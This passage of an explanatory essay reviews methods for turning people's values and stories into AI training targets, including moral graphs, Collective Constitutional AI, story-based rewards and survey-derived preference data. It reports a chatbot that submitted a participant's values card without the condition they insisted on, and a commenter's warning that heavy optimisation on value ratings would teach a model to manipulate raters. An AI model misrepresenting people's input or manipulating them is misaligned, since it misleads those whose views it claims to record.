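Here N is the number of values, the sum covers every value u with a link to v, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose people judge "being there when he hears" wiser than both "shielding him from pain" and "telling him promptly", and "helping him take it in" wiser than "being there". Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.41 for "helping him take it in", 0.34 for "being there", and 0.125 for each of the other two. "Helping him take it in" scores highest with only one link pointing to it, because that link comes from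 a value that has two links pointing to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and following the chain of referrals.

The chain works only if wisdom judgments carry over, so that if one value is wiser than a second, and the second is wiser than a third, the first is also wiser than the third. Nobody in this example directly compared "helping him take it in" with "shielding him from pain". Klingefjord and colleagues think judgments carry over for at least one step, but accept that longer chains need more research.

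The graph also doesn't remove the need to choose a rule. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example were values, and people's judgments of wisdom split as the raters' preferences did. If a link needs only a majority, A has links from both of the others and PageRank ranks it first. Under the stricter rule, a 45% minority is large enough to remove both of A's links. That leaves only the link from C to B, so PageRank ranks B first. The researchers say that the graph makes no recommendation between two values when people disagree about them, so a developer would have to check for missing links before trusting the scores. The method's appeal depends largely on such close splits being rare, as they were in the trial.

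### The trial with 500 Americans

The participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions to discuss. A Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do, a parent asked how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. Almost everyone (97%) ended up with a values card, and the typical participant took 15 minutes. The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 links.

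For the homework question, participants agreed that igniting curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline, but the graph doesn't rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. On abortion, they thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with their confusion than to tell them to follow their intuition. Republicans and Democrats tended to express slightly different values, but people who started from different values often agreed that a third was wiser than either. Among the 71 links between values that had enough votes to judge, the Meaning Alignment Institute found only two where people disagreed too much about which value was wiser.

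Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, even though the topics included abortion. Each person also saw their value in the graph between one that others had judged wiser and one that they had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. About 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants.

The links have less support than the sample size suggests. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they gave 1,500 answers, or at most 15 per link on average. Even if Americans were evenly divided about a link, 10 or more out of 15 people would say yes about 15% of the time. Some of the 100 links could therefore be due to chance, and PageRank would carry those errors to the values further along the chain.

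Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. They showed people cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to use for the question each person had picked. People selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. But the result seems to conflict with their view that values depend heavily on context, because cards about abortion apparently suited homework as well as cards about homework did. The cards may express broadly useful values, or they may be so agreeable that people would approve of them for almost any question.

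### A comparison with Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgments replace human labels as training data. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers tried in 2023, the public writes the principles. People submit statements on a website called Pol.is and vote on one another's, and the statements with the broadest support go into the constitution.

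Combining people's statements into a constitution is a cheap way to consult many people, and everyone can read the result. However, the statements can be vague, such as Klingefjord and colleagues' examples "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can agree with the second but want opposite answers for the woman whose father is in hospital. A constitution also doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict, whereas a link in a moral graph records the context in which one value takes priority over another.

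The researchers ran two Pol.is consultations for comparison, each with 300 Americans. One repeated the Anthropic study's question about rules for a chatbot. The other used the abortion question and started from 25 replies from the moral graph trial. Participants in the moral graph trial gave higher ratings than the Pol.is participants on every relevant question, including whether their contributions expressed what they cared about and whether they trusted the process.

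This shows that people preferred the experience, as one might expect when a chatbot spends 15 minutes asking about their values and writing them up. Nobody trained models on the two results and compared them, so the finding doesn't show whether a moral graph would produce a better chatbot. A fairer test of the graph itself would give everyone the same interview, combine half of the cards by voting and half by links, and ask people to compare the advice each version produced.

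### Do the cards express what people meant?

People can feel well represented without being accurately represented, as one published transcript shows. The researchers' program rated this participant's first reply the most ideological of any participant's. The participant wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the chatbot asked for a story, they described a time in college when they thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion. They remembered being scared, and said they had since matured in their faith and now tried to think of how others would feel.

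The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card left out the fear, the concern for others and the change of mind, and added feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which the participant had never mentioned. The participant accepted the card only for Christians and objected that encouraging people in other religions would violate their own faith. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, but the institute's stated aim was a single model for everyone. The participant repeated "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them and submitted the card without that condition.

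Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to a more personal value. In a sense it did, but the card left out part of the story, including the one condition the participant insisted on. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but independent readers could check by comparing a random sample of cards with the conversations behind them.

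One worry is that the chatbot puts values into people's heads. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, the chatbot double-checks that it has found real values at stake in a person's choices, and has not planted them or settled for something that merely sounds good. This is a sensible instruction, but it relies on the chatbot to catch errors it may have introduced itself.

The 89% figure for fairness has a similar problem. Participants judged whether their value was in a fair position, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers cite the figure as evidence that people endorse the winning value ahead of their own. Someone can think they lost fairly and still think they were right. The institute's first report also warns that participants judged only the process, because they had no trained model to use, and that satisfaction will probably fall once a graph has consequences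 that some people dislike.

### Whose stories shape the graph?

Personal stories played a limited part in the trial. The chatbot could ask for one but didn't have to, and it often did so only after other questions had failed. The researchers did not compare the cards that came from stories with those that came from other answers, so the trial can't show whether stories improved the cards.

GPT-4, rather than the participants, writes the stories that create the links, following instructions to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. People might agree with a link because the story is persuasive, just as people's moral judgments shifted when a chatbot argued with them. The low level of disagreement could therefore mean that people largely agree about wisdom, or that each of them read a good argument for one side.

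A simple experiment could test whether participants are judging the values or the writing. For each pair of values, GPT-4 would write two equally convincing stories, one for each direction of change, and each participant would read one at random. If 80% thought a parent became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and 20% thought so of a parent who moved the other way, the link from discipline to curiosity would be sound. If 70% thought the second parent became wiser too, the votes would mostly reflect the writing.

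Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories could introduce the model's biases, and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest instead using real changes that participants describe in their interviews. Doreen might say that she used to think good news and bad news should travel equally fast, until the week her uncle died. Other carers could then judge whether she had learned something. This would bring the method much closer to narrative elicitation, but real stories would be messier, and there might be none for many pairs of values.

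### Does experience count for more?

In an ordinary vote, a few people who know a situation well can lose to many who don't. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a moral graph avoids this, because people may recognise a wiser value even if they could not have expressed it themselves.

They tested this on the abortion question. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These contained 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations. As the researchers added more people's judgments to the graph, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

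The result is encouraging because nobody had told the participants whose experience was relevant. But it concerns one value on one question, and about four in five of the conversations led to other values. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card had also once expected to have an abortion, but drew a very different lesson from it. A stronger test would choose the relevant experience in advance for several questions, track all the values that people with that experience express, and check whether these rise more than equally common values from everyone else.

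### When people's interests conflict

Some disagreements remain even when everyone understands everyone else's values. Suppose the question is how much of her elderly father's care a daughter should take on. Most voters are not carers, and they might judge devotion to a parent wiser than protecting one's own health. The link would then pass easily, and the burden would fall on the carers. This is the same as the Pell Grant problem, except that it involves judgments about which value is wiser instead of preferences.

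Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many apparent conflicts about values are clashes between slogans or disappear once people specify the context. When a conflict is real, people may still agree on a third value that balances the first two. The researchers leave out the cases where no such value exists, which they estimate at about 4%.

They accept that the method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side can gain only if the other loses. They expect such conflicts to appear as cycles, in which people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. For these cases, they suggest giving different groups different models or holding an ordinary vote. The trial produced one small cycle, whose links they ignored. But the daughter's case would produce no cycle, because the majority's view is consistent. A developer would have to check separately how the people whom that view disadvantages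 had voted.

The three trial questions also asked people to advise a stranger or describe an event, so most participants had little personally at stake. A question about taxes or access to medical care would be a harder test, as would a trial in another country. Klingefjord and colleagues name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where the method might work differently. OpenAI funded the trial, and one of the three researchers did most of the work while employed there, which is another reason for people with no connection to the method to replicate the trial.

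### What has followed

In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger graph with 100 questions and participants from around the world, and then a model trained on it. *Wise AI*, Klingefjord's grant proposal for the next stage, promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper. The grant's final report gives no results and says the project got its funding from other sources. The institute's *Research Applications* lists a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress, along with a draft paper comparing the method with RLHF and Collective Constitutional AI.

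In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small Llama model that marks which parts of its answers draw on which values. However, a language model generated the considerations in its training data, so the model isn't a test of whether the values of the 500 Americans would make a chatbot wiser.

One commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the post that announced the 2024 paper, admired the work but doubted that the format of the values in a moral graph would prevent over-optimisation. The commenter argued that a model optimised hard enough to produce text that people rate highly on a given value would learn to manipulate those people, as it might with any other score, but thought the method's early results were good because a language model trained on human writing interprets the cards moderately. The commenter also warned against letting an AI propose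 changes to the graph that it is then trained on, and asked whether the results would survive reasonable changes to the process, of which the reversed stories would be one.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from chatbots to institutions. They argue that a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommendation system, a daily user count for the company and quarterly revenue for the market, and that each step loses part of what the person wanted. To prevent this, they call for "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate values from passing wants and include some of the reasons behind those values. They give the moral graph as an example.

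They criticise preferences for mixing values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. They also criticise constitutions and other plain text, because an instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. A values card is more specific, but it is still text that a language model has to interpret. The graph adds much more structure between cards than within them.

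Edelman and colleagues retell the trial with 500 Americans rather than report a new one. They say that 89% of participants found both the process and the output fair, although the original question was about the position of each person's own value. They call their general approach "still mostly theoretical" and leave open whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations. But they suggest that AI representatives might one day use such graphs to negotiate for the public when decisions must be made too quickly for a vote. Before anyone relied on such a representative, each link in the graph would need judgments from far more than 15 people, including the people the decision would affect.

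## How can stories be turned into instructions or training data for an AI?

Developers can build other alignment targets from people's stories besides a moral graph. They can turn a story into a rule for a written specification, like the constitution in Constitutional AI. They can keep it as a worked case, which pairs a situation with a recommended response and the reasons for it, and show it to a model as an example. They can use a conversation about the story to build a personal reward model, which scores answers as one particular person would. They can also have a language model generate preference labels from the story by inventing similar questions, writing two answers to each and marking one as better.

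| Route | What the developer extracts | Who can check it | What is easily lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | A rule and the conditions for it | The teller and anyone else who can read it | Conditions that nobody thought to write down |
| Worked case | The situation, the response and the reasons | The teller | How far the case applies to other situations |
| Personal reward model | Predictions of the teller's judgments | The teller, by judging new cases | A readable account of why an answer scored well |
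| Generated preference labels | Invented questions with a better and a worse answer | The teller, but usually only for a sample | The teller's reasons and the original experience |

Whichever method developers use, they need a way to decide which parts of a story apply to other situations. They now usually use a language model for this, because few can afford to pay people to read thousands of stories.

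### Learning from written stories

Quixote, a system from Georgia Tech, is an early example of training on stories. It turned stories written by crowd workers into rewards for the characters in a simulated bank robbery (Harrison and Riedl, 2016, *Learning From Stories*).

A program grouped similar sentences from the stories into events and discarded sentences that didn't fit any group. It worked out which orders of events were plausible, matched the events to the 97 actions available in the simulation, and arranged the resulting plots in a branching tree. The software earned a reward for each action that moved the robbery along a branch. Without the stories, the software was rewarded for getting the robber out with the money, and it had him walk in, empty the cash register and leave without dealing with anyone. In every plot drawn from the stories, he dealt with the bank teller or the police.

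The results depended on how closely an event had to match an action. A loose threshold left 2,936 plots in the tree, and a strict one left three. The software also learned from the stories how people expect a robbery to go, rather than how they should act. In Georgia Tech's announcement, Riedl called the technique a primitive first step towards moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose.

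*Learning Norms from Stories* used existing stories from the *Goofus & Gallant* comic to train a language model called BERT. After training on half of 1,387 sentences from the comic, BERT correctly classified 90.8% of the rest as good or bad behaviour. Before this training it got 61.4% right, and a group of 20 people got 81.8% right.

BERT did less well on other stories. It classified 74.1% of sentences correctly in *Plotto*, an old book of plot ideas for writers, but the reported precision and recall imply that about 74% of those sentences belonged to one class. Always choosing that class would have been about as accurate, although BERT could partly distinguish the two classes. With further training on *Plotto*, its accuracy rose to 83.8%. BERT also classified each sentence without the ones before it, so it would have had to classify Doreen's "I said not yet" without the information that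 Len was dead.

These methods suit shared norms, because agreement among many writers is useful evidence of such norms. Quixote treats as noise a detail that only one writer mentions, but in a personal account that detail may be the most informative part.

### From Doreen's story to two ranked answers

Suppose a developer wants to use Doreen's account of the six days to train a chatbot that advises other families. A language model summarizes what mattered to her: "She protected her father from distress until he was strong enough to cope." Doreen had not mentioned distress. The model has supplied a common reason for keeping bad news from an ill person, and unless somebody asks Doreen, this reason will replace her own.

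The developer shows her the sentence, and she corrects it. "It wasn't to spare him. He was going to be upset whenever he heard. But he'd have lost it by teatime and I'd have had to tell him all over again. And I shouldn't have said not yet." A more tired carer might have approved the original sentence, which was more flattering.

The model then writes a rule with its context: "If someone is too confused to take in news of a death, and the confusion should pass, wait until it has passed and somebody can stay with them. Do not give a false answer in the meantime." The model made two more choices in writing this rule. It added the condition that the confusion should pass, which Doreen had taken for granted. Without that condition, a family following the rule would never tell someone with advanced dementia about a death. It also turned her regret about the words "not yet" into a ban on false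 answers, though she may have meant only that they made it sound as if Len could still ring.

To produce a preference label, the model invents another family. An infection has left the mother confused, and she keeps asking for her sister, who has died. One answer advises the family to tell the mother they will talk about her sister when the mother feels better. The other advises them to say her sister is on holiday. The model marks the first answer as better because it fits the rule.

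By this stage, the model has chosen the situation, written both answers and ranked them, while Doreen has contributed a rule she may only have skimmed.

The developer should therefore hide the ranking and ask Doreen to choose. Interviews have been poor at predicting people's decisions, so her approval of the rule does not show that she would apply it this way. She might reject both answers, because a frightened woman who is told they will talk about her sister later will keep asking. The developer would then know that the rule needs another condition.

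### Can models extract the point of a story?

Researchers have tested the step from a story to a general lesson more than any other. Guan, Liu and Huang (2022), in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, found that models had difficulty connecting Chinese and English stories with their morals. Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Story Morals*, tested GPT-4 on 144 texts, including folktales, film summaries, political news and personal stories from Reddit.

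GPT-4 summarised each text, named the protagonist and antagonist, identified the topic, and then stated the moral in one sentence. Students also wrote morals for the same texts. For each text, three crowd workers compared GPT-4's moral with two of the students' and picked the most applicable. A majority picked GPT-4's for 68% of the texts. Random picking would have given it a majority for at most a third.

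GPT-4 could write morals that readers found fitting, but Hobson and colleagues define a moral as the lesson the narrator wants to convey, and they did not ask the narrators. That matters little for a fable whose author is long dead. For Doreen's story, though, readers might well prefer "Compassion sometimes means waiting for the right moment" to anything she would say. The sequence of questions could also distort a personal account. When asked for the antagonist, the model might wrongly name her father because he shouted at her, though it could also answer that there was none.

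Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found that readers' preferences can hide a loss of variety. They translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each summary, for a total of 588. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote morals, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

In a separate survey with over 2,100 comparisons, readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. On average, the two large models' morals were also closer in meaning to a person's moral than a second person's moral was. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's morals included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

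Wu and Piper also had language models label the morals with Schwartz's ten values. Some of the human morals, such as "Fate takes strange paths", fit none of these values very well. GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals as expressing none of the ten, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. With Gemini, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the labeller, but with both, the models' morals favoured common values such as security and benevolence and under-represented rarer ones such as power.

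Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the original human morals because they looked like AI output, which could have exaggerated the difference, but the comparisons of meaning came out the same when they put those morals back. Their texts were summaries of novels, so the size of the effect may differ for personal accounts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also no longer recent models.

If the effect does carry over, asking Doreen whether she agrees with the model's polished lesson is a poor check. She might prefer the model's wording, as other readers did, and so might 500 other carers who would have written quite different lessons. A simple precaution is to ask tellers to write their own lesson before they see the model's.

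### A reward model built from a conversation

A developer can give a language model the whole conversation with a person and have it judge new cases, rather than compressing the person's view into a rule. Blair, Larson and Law built such a system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, and described it in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024). Their follow-up, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), gives the full algorithm and focuses on whether guided reflection helps.

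Their main example is a simulated farm. Four agents each own an orchard on a small grid, and the user has to say whether one of them, shown in blue, behaves respectfully. The system works as follows:

1. It sorts a large pool of recorded behaviour into groups of similar cases and picks the most typical case from each group.
2. The user says in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful in each case, and why.
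3. A language model guesses which features the user relied on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it picked up litter.
4. The user responds and can explain the original cases again if their view has changed.
5. The system looks for the new case it is least sure about, asks the user to explain it, and repeats this until its uncertainty is low.

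To measure uncertainty, the system uses the probabilities that the language model gives to the two possible verdicts:

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 give an uncertainty of 0.20, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90, so the second case is a better one to ask about. The finished reward model is the language model with the whole conversation in its prompt, and it gives a reward when it assigns "respectful" the higher probability.

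The two studies had 30 participants in total, all from the University of Waterloo. To save time, each person went through steps 4 and 5 at most once. They then labelled 50 cases, some of which were used to test the reward model. The baseline used the same kind of language model and the same way of choosing examples. It included the user's explanations but not the guesses and suggestions, so it effectively tested worked cases without guided reflection.

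| Method | Respect on the farm (21 people) | Self-driving car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from each participant | 48% | 77% |

The farm figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. The networks in the table are small and received a numerical description of each case.

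Guided reflection beat explained examples in both studies, although the second had only nine participants, so its result is uncertain. It did best in the farm study, where participants disagreed about what respect meant. They used 12 features between them, and only two participants relied on the same set, so a network trained on everybody's labels was useless for predicting individuals. People disagreed less about the car dilemmas, and ordinary labels worked much better there than in the farm study.

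The labels were also quicker to collect, even though the conversation needed only a handful of examples. At the speed people worked, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the farm study, where the conversation took 16, and about seven minutes in the car study, where it took more than 18.

Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, then labelled the test cases by the revised idea, which makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. The reward model was given that part of the conversation but the baseline was not, so some of the nine-point gain on the farm may come from the system predicting views it had helped to create. Blair and colleagues treat these revisions as evidence that reflection is useful, and for some people it probably was. Giving a control group irrelevant suggestions could show how easily people adopt whatever the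 system proposes.

Neither study asked participants for an experience of their own. The system asked participants to reflect on examples, so the results support asking people for reasons and questioning them about those reasons. The results do not show that a life story would help, though a developer could test this by using Doreen's six days as her first case.

### From survey answers to training data

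Researchers have also used language models to expand survey answers into training data. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, July 2026) provides about 500,000 preference labels based on the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. The first release uses answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries.

Agarwal and colleagues kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. For each respondent and question group, they gave a language model the respondent's answers and details such as age and sex. The model wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with one answer that fitted the respondent's values and one that did not. A model then expanded those answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply.

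The generated labels preserved much of the difference between countries. A simple program could tell which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers, and 78.0% of the time using the labels. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate Llama model for each country and compared the models' answers to workplace and social dilemmas with an independent study of national cultures. Training brought each model closer to its country, with an average error 15.7% to 27.7% lower than the untrained model's, but the five models remained so similar to each other that they kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries.

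The researchers read a sample of the labels to see whether they matched the survey, and people from India, Brazil and Japan judged whether the trained models' answers were typical of their country. The survey respondents did not check the dilemmas written on their behalf, and someone who said that family is very important may disagree with the model's answer about whether to turn down a job abroad. The model has to invent a situation in which to apply a general survey answer, whereas Doreen's story provides a real one and the model must work out how far it generalises.

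In November 2026, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used survey answers differently. They did not turn a person's profile into training data. Instead, language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict, with short answers favouring each side, and the researchers trained a small add-on to a Llama model for each of Schwartz's 19 values. A person's scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire then determine which add-ons to use for a given question:

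priority of a value = person's centred score × relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1)

Suppose Doreen asks whether to tell her father about Len on the ward. Her centred score for caring is 1.27, and we can assume scores of 0.90 for dependability and −0.40 for tradition. If the first two values are fully relevant and tradition is partly relevant, the priorities are 1.27, 0.90 and −0.20. The system picks the two highest and instructs the model to favour caring and dependability and play down tradition. This instruction doesn't cover what to do when caring and dependability conflict, as they did for Doreen.

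Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the system on 152 real profiles. They measured how well the order of the values expressed in an answer matched the order in the person's profile, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The ordinary model scored 0.13, and adding the person's demographics made no difference. Giving the model the full profile raised the score to 0.29. Naming only the two most relevant values, along with any to play down, raised it to 0.37, and using the trained add-ons as well raised it to 0.52.

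So selecting the relevant values helped more than supplying all of them, and the same should be true of the details in a story. However, one language model selected the values and another judged whether the answers expressed them. When 51 people rated answers written with the two selected values in the prompt, they found those values only slightly more prominent than in ordinary answers (4.62 compared with 4.44 on a six-point scale). Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately did not ask people whether the advice suited their own values, because people might reward advice they liked for other reasons. That concern is fair, but it means the study doesn't show whether people would recognise their own values in the answers.

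The match was worst for people who prioritized power and achievement. Wu and Piper's models also under-represented these values in the morals they wrote. A model that extracts values from stories may therefore be least accurate for tellers whose values differ most from the ones it tends to express.

### Comparisons between surveys, ratings and narratives

To find out which source of values works best, researchers would have to collect stories, ratings and survey answers from the same people and train otherwise identical models on each. None of these projects did so, but two compared some of these sources.

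Agarwal and colleagues compared a model trained on PLURAL's survey-based labels with one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between AI answers. Evaluators in India judged the survey-based model's answers to be more typical of their country 62% of the time. Evaluators in Brazil did so 52% of the time, which is not a clear difference. The datasets came from different people, and the evaluators saw only the questions on which an automatic judge had scored the two models furthest apart.

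Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained models for ten cultures on answers to the World Values Survey, on narrative material, or on both. The most useful narrative material was NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with the social norms that apply in each country. They then tested how well the models recognised posts that people in each culture find offensive. These are the average scores out of 100, on a measure called F1 that penalises both missed offensive posts and false alarms:

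| Model | Survey only | NormAd only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 38.4 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.2 | 37.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.3 | 47.7 |

Adding the situations helped Llama a lot but made little difference to the other two models. It also made all three more culturally distinct, meaning the model trained for a culture came closer to being the best one for that culture's posts. Some of the changes in score may have had little to do with culture, because training also affected how often models gave a valid answer.

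The experiment suggests that descriptions of concrete situations can complement survey answers. But NormAd describes what is polite in a country and contains no accounts of people's own experiences.

### Cost, privacy and consent

Collecting the stories may cost relatively little. Paying 500 carers for 15 minutes each at $8 an hour, the rate Agarwal and colleagues paid their evaluators, would cost $1,000, plus the cost of any review. In that time, each carer would tell a story, correct the extracted rule and choose between a few pairs of answers. Computing costs depend more on the method. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that rereads a whole conversation to judge every answer can become too expensive for large-scale training. They suggest having the language model write a short scoring program instead, which would be cheaper to run but less flexible.

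Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider value profiles sensitive personal data and think systems should use them only with informed consent that people can withdraw. They did not publish their participants' profiles because the consent terms did not allow it. A story reveals more than 19 scores do, and it is rarely about one person. Doreen could agree to share hers, but it also describes her father's confusion and Jean's part in the family's affairs, and neither of them has agreed to share it.

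The written rule exposes the people in Doreen's story least, because it mentions no names, hospital or dates. A conversational reward model needs the full conversation every time it scores an answer, so somebody has to store it, but deleting the conversation also deletes the reward model. If a developer has already trained a chatbot on labels generated from the story, deleting the story does not undo the training. To remove the story's influence reliably, the developer would have to train again without those labels. Doreen should know this before she agrees, and she should be able to let her own assistant use the story without letting a company train a public chatbot on it.

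Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice tailored to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, whoever gives it. They recommend telling users when a system has tailored its answers. A company that knew how much "not yet" still bothered Doreen could give her kinder advice or use her guilt to sell her a more expensive care home.
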